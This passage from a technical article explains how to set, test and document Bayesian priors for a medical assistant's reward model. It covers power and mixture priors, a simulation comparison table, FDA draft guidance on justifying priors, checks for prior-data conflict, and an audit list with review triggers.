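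Another option is to choose γ from the data. One method picks the value that makes the new data most probable, which is about 0.01 for the brevity weight and makes that weight 0.97. A cruder method, test-then-pool, keeps the whole prior if a test finds no conflict and otherwise drops it. With a 5% threshold, this method is too sensitive to small changes in the data, because the brevity weight would be 0.11 if 116 of the 200 patients chose the shorter answer but 0.36 if 118 did.

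*Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Extrapolation of Treatment Effects* (Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods in simulations based on six real treatments. The methods used results from earlier trials, mostly in adults, as a prior for a new trial in another group, usually children. The first three columns of figures show the typical mean squared error divided by the error from using the new trial alone, so a figure below 1 means the prior reduced the error.

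| Method | Same effect in both groups | Half the effect in the new group | No effect in the new group | 95% ranges containing the truth when there was no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all the data | 0.08 | 0.72 | 2.66 | 4% |
| Fixed power prior | 0.20 | 0.66 | 1.78 | 55% |
| Robust mixture, fixed share | 0.27 | 0.76 | 1.35 | 88% |
| Robust mixture, share set by the data | 0.09 | 0.75 | 2.21 | 62% |
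| Test-then-pool, test for a difference | 0.59 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 78% |
| Commensurate prior | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 94% |

A commensurate prior treats the two groups' effects as related but different, and estimates from the data how far apart they are. Fauvel and colleagues judged that it best balanced accuracy and robustness when well tuned, but no method was best on every measure. The data-driven mixture gave its wide part only the smallest share that removed a detectable conflict, and its ranges were much less reliable than the fixed mixture's. The figures combine strong and weak settings of each method, so they compare the methods only roughly.

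In the simulations, priors made real effects easier to detect but also produced more false positives. Most methods had almost no advantage over an ordinary test allowed the same rate of false positives.

Tempered updating leaves the prior unchanged and raises the likelihood of the new data to a power. A power below 1 gives the new data less influence, which is useful when the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong or the raters' answers are not independent, but it also makes a mistaken prior harder to correct. With a power of 0.5, the brevity weight falls from 0.28 to 0.16. A power of 10 would raise it to 0.80, the same as a power prior with γ = 0.1, but the stated standard deviation would be 0.05 instead of 0.14, as if 2,000 patients had answered. Weakening the prior is therefore a better way to correct an overconfident expert than overstating the amount of data.

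### Documenting the prior

Clinical trials offer the most developed model for documenting a prior, because companies must justify their priors to a regulator. According to FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of the agency's draft guidance, companies should specify and justify the prior in the trial's protocol and describe its influence on the results. In an FDA interview, agency statistician James Travis said the work should start with a systematic review of all relevant information, with a reason for including or excluding each source. Companies should not leave out evidence that casts doubt on the drug. For the medical assistant, such evidence might be a log of complaints about long answers that nobody showed to the physicians.

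Ji (2026) turns the draft into a checklist in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*. A company should run the simulations described earlier, explain each prior and any discount, plan sensitivity analyses for prior-data conflict, define unacceptable performance, and provide its code, software versions and random seeds. After the trial, according to Viele, the company reports the original plan with any amendments, and the results under both the main and alternative priors.

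Viele also explains how to report the strength of a prior that responds to the data. The prior's effective sample size varies with the results, and a single average would hide that variation, so analysts plot the effective sample size against the possible results. For the 80/20 mixture, it is about 360 pairs if the 200 choices imply a brevity weight of 0, and about 4 if they imply a weight of 1. At a weight of 0.4 it is about minus 45, because the two parts of the mixture disagree and leave the developers less certain than the choices alone would.

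The FDA published the guidance as a draft for comment in January 2026, and even the final version will not be binding. RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, reports that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, worries that the documentation and sensitivity analysis could be too burdensome for companies. For a reward with three weights, the record would fit on a few pages. With fifty features, developers could write the fullest justifications for the priors that are equivalent to the most preference pairs. They can't easily reproduce the regulator's review, though. A drug company's statisticians know that someone outside the company will read their justification and may reject it, but often nobody outside the developer reviews the priors in a reward model.

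### What the cheap tests miss

A prior can conflict with data only where the data are informative. In the earlier example of linked features, the choices revealed only the sum of the completeness and length weights. The physicians' guesses for the two weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, added up to 1, and unlimited data put the sum at 0.5. This gives a z of −0.71, a p of 0.48 and about one bit of surprise. The test detects no conflict, although the true weights are 1.5 and −1.

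Refitting does better here. If the developers remove the prior, any two weights that add up to 0.5 fit equally well, so the software will fail or return an arbitrary pair. They can also compare the width of the posterior with that of the prior, for combinations of weights as well as for single ones. The standard deviation of the difference between the two weights is 0.71 both before and after the data arrive, so the model's estimate of that difference comes entirely from the physicians.

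Neither method can detect a feature missing from the formula, or a preference that the raters' guidelines removed from the labels, because those errors don't show up in the data. The remaining tests need new data, but most need only a little. A hundred patient comparisons cost about $130 at the rate Banerjee and colleagues estimated.

The most direct test is to have patients compare answers with shorter versions that are just as complete, which separates the linked features. If the physicians' prior for brevity is as narrow as 0.1 and the true weight is 1, about 40 such pairs should typically produce 7 bits of surprise. With a wider prior, the pairs may not raise an alarm, but the estimate improves whether or not they do. In the example with linked features, 100 of these pairs would move the length weight from −0.25 to −0.78 with less than 4 bits of surprise, because the physicians had allowed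 for being wrong.

When an algorithm chooses the comparisons, the developers can mix in random ones and check the reward model's predictions on those separately. A brevity weight of 0.28 predicts that 57% of patients will choose an answer that is one unit shorter than the alternative. If 33 random pairs test brevity, the model predicts that patients will choose the shorter answer about 19 times, and they will actually choose it about 24 times. Chance could easily explain that gap. With 100 pairs the counts are 57 and 73, and a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance. As with seed questions, errors on random pairs can also point to a property that nobody listed, such as reading level or the number of warnings.

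Raters from outside the panel can reveal preferences that the physicians and the people they trained don't share. The developers should fit separate weights for these raters before pooling their labels with other labels. For the medical assistant, they should include people unlike those who usually volunteer, such as patients who read slowly or are using a second language.

Open comments can reveal a feature that no comparison was designed to test. The most useful ones come from patients who chose the answer that the model scored much lower. If one in ten of these patients would mention length without prompting, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 comments will mention it. The developers still have to refit the model with the suggested feature to see whether it matters.

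The last test takes the most resources because it needs a trained policy. Patients compare answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric or the reward scores. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, language-model judges reversed their verdict when they judged without the rubric, and patients might do the same. If the reward has risen but patients choose the new answers in 40 or fewer of 100 comparisons, training has probably made the answers worse in a way that the reward doesn't measure.

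### An audit list

Before patients' choices arrive, the developers should record:

- each expert's original replies, reasons and interests, with their scores on the seed questions;
- the prior built from those replies, any discount, and how many pairs it is worth for each weight;
- the features that the panel considered and rejected, and who rejected them;
- the conclusions that the refits will test, and the mixture or power prior they will use if one of them fails.

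The thresholds below are suggestions, and a team should set its own before it sees any results.

| Result that triggers a review | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded conclusion changes when the prior is 3.5 times wider | Developers | Switch to the prior chosen in advance, or collect more pairs |
| More than 7 bits of surprise on any weight | Analyst | Check the choice model and the sample, then ask the experts about their reasons |
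| A combination of weights is as uncertain after the data as before | Developers | Build pairs that separate the features before training the policy |
| Several comments, or errors on random pairs, point to the same unlisted feature | Review group | Reopen the feature set |
| Patients prefer the answers from before training | Review group | Pause training and reopen the feature set or rubric |

The review group should include patients and at least one person who did not help choose the original features. Any member should be able to reopen the feature set without the physicians' agreement. The physicians can argue against adding brevity as a feature, but they should not be able to stop the developers from testing it.
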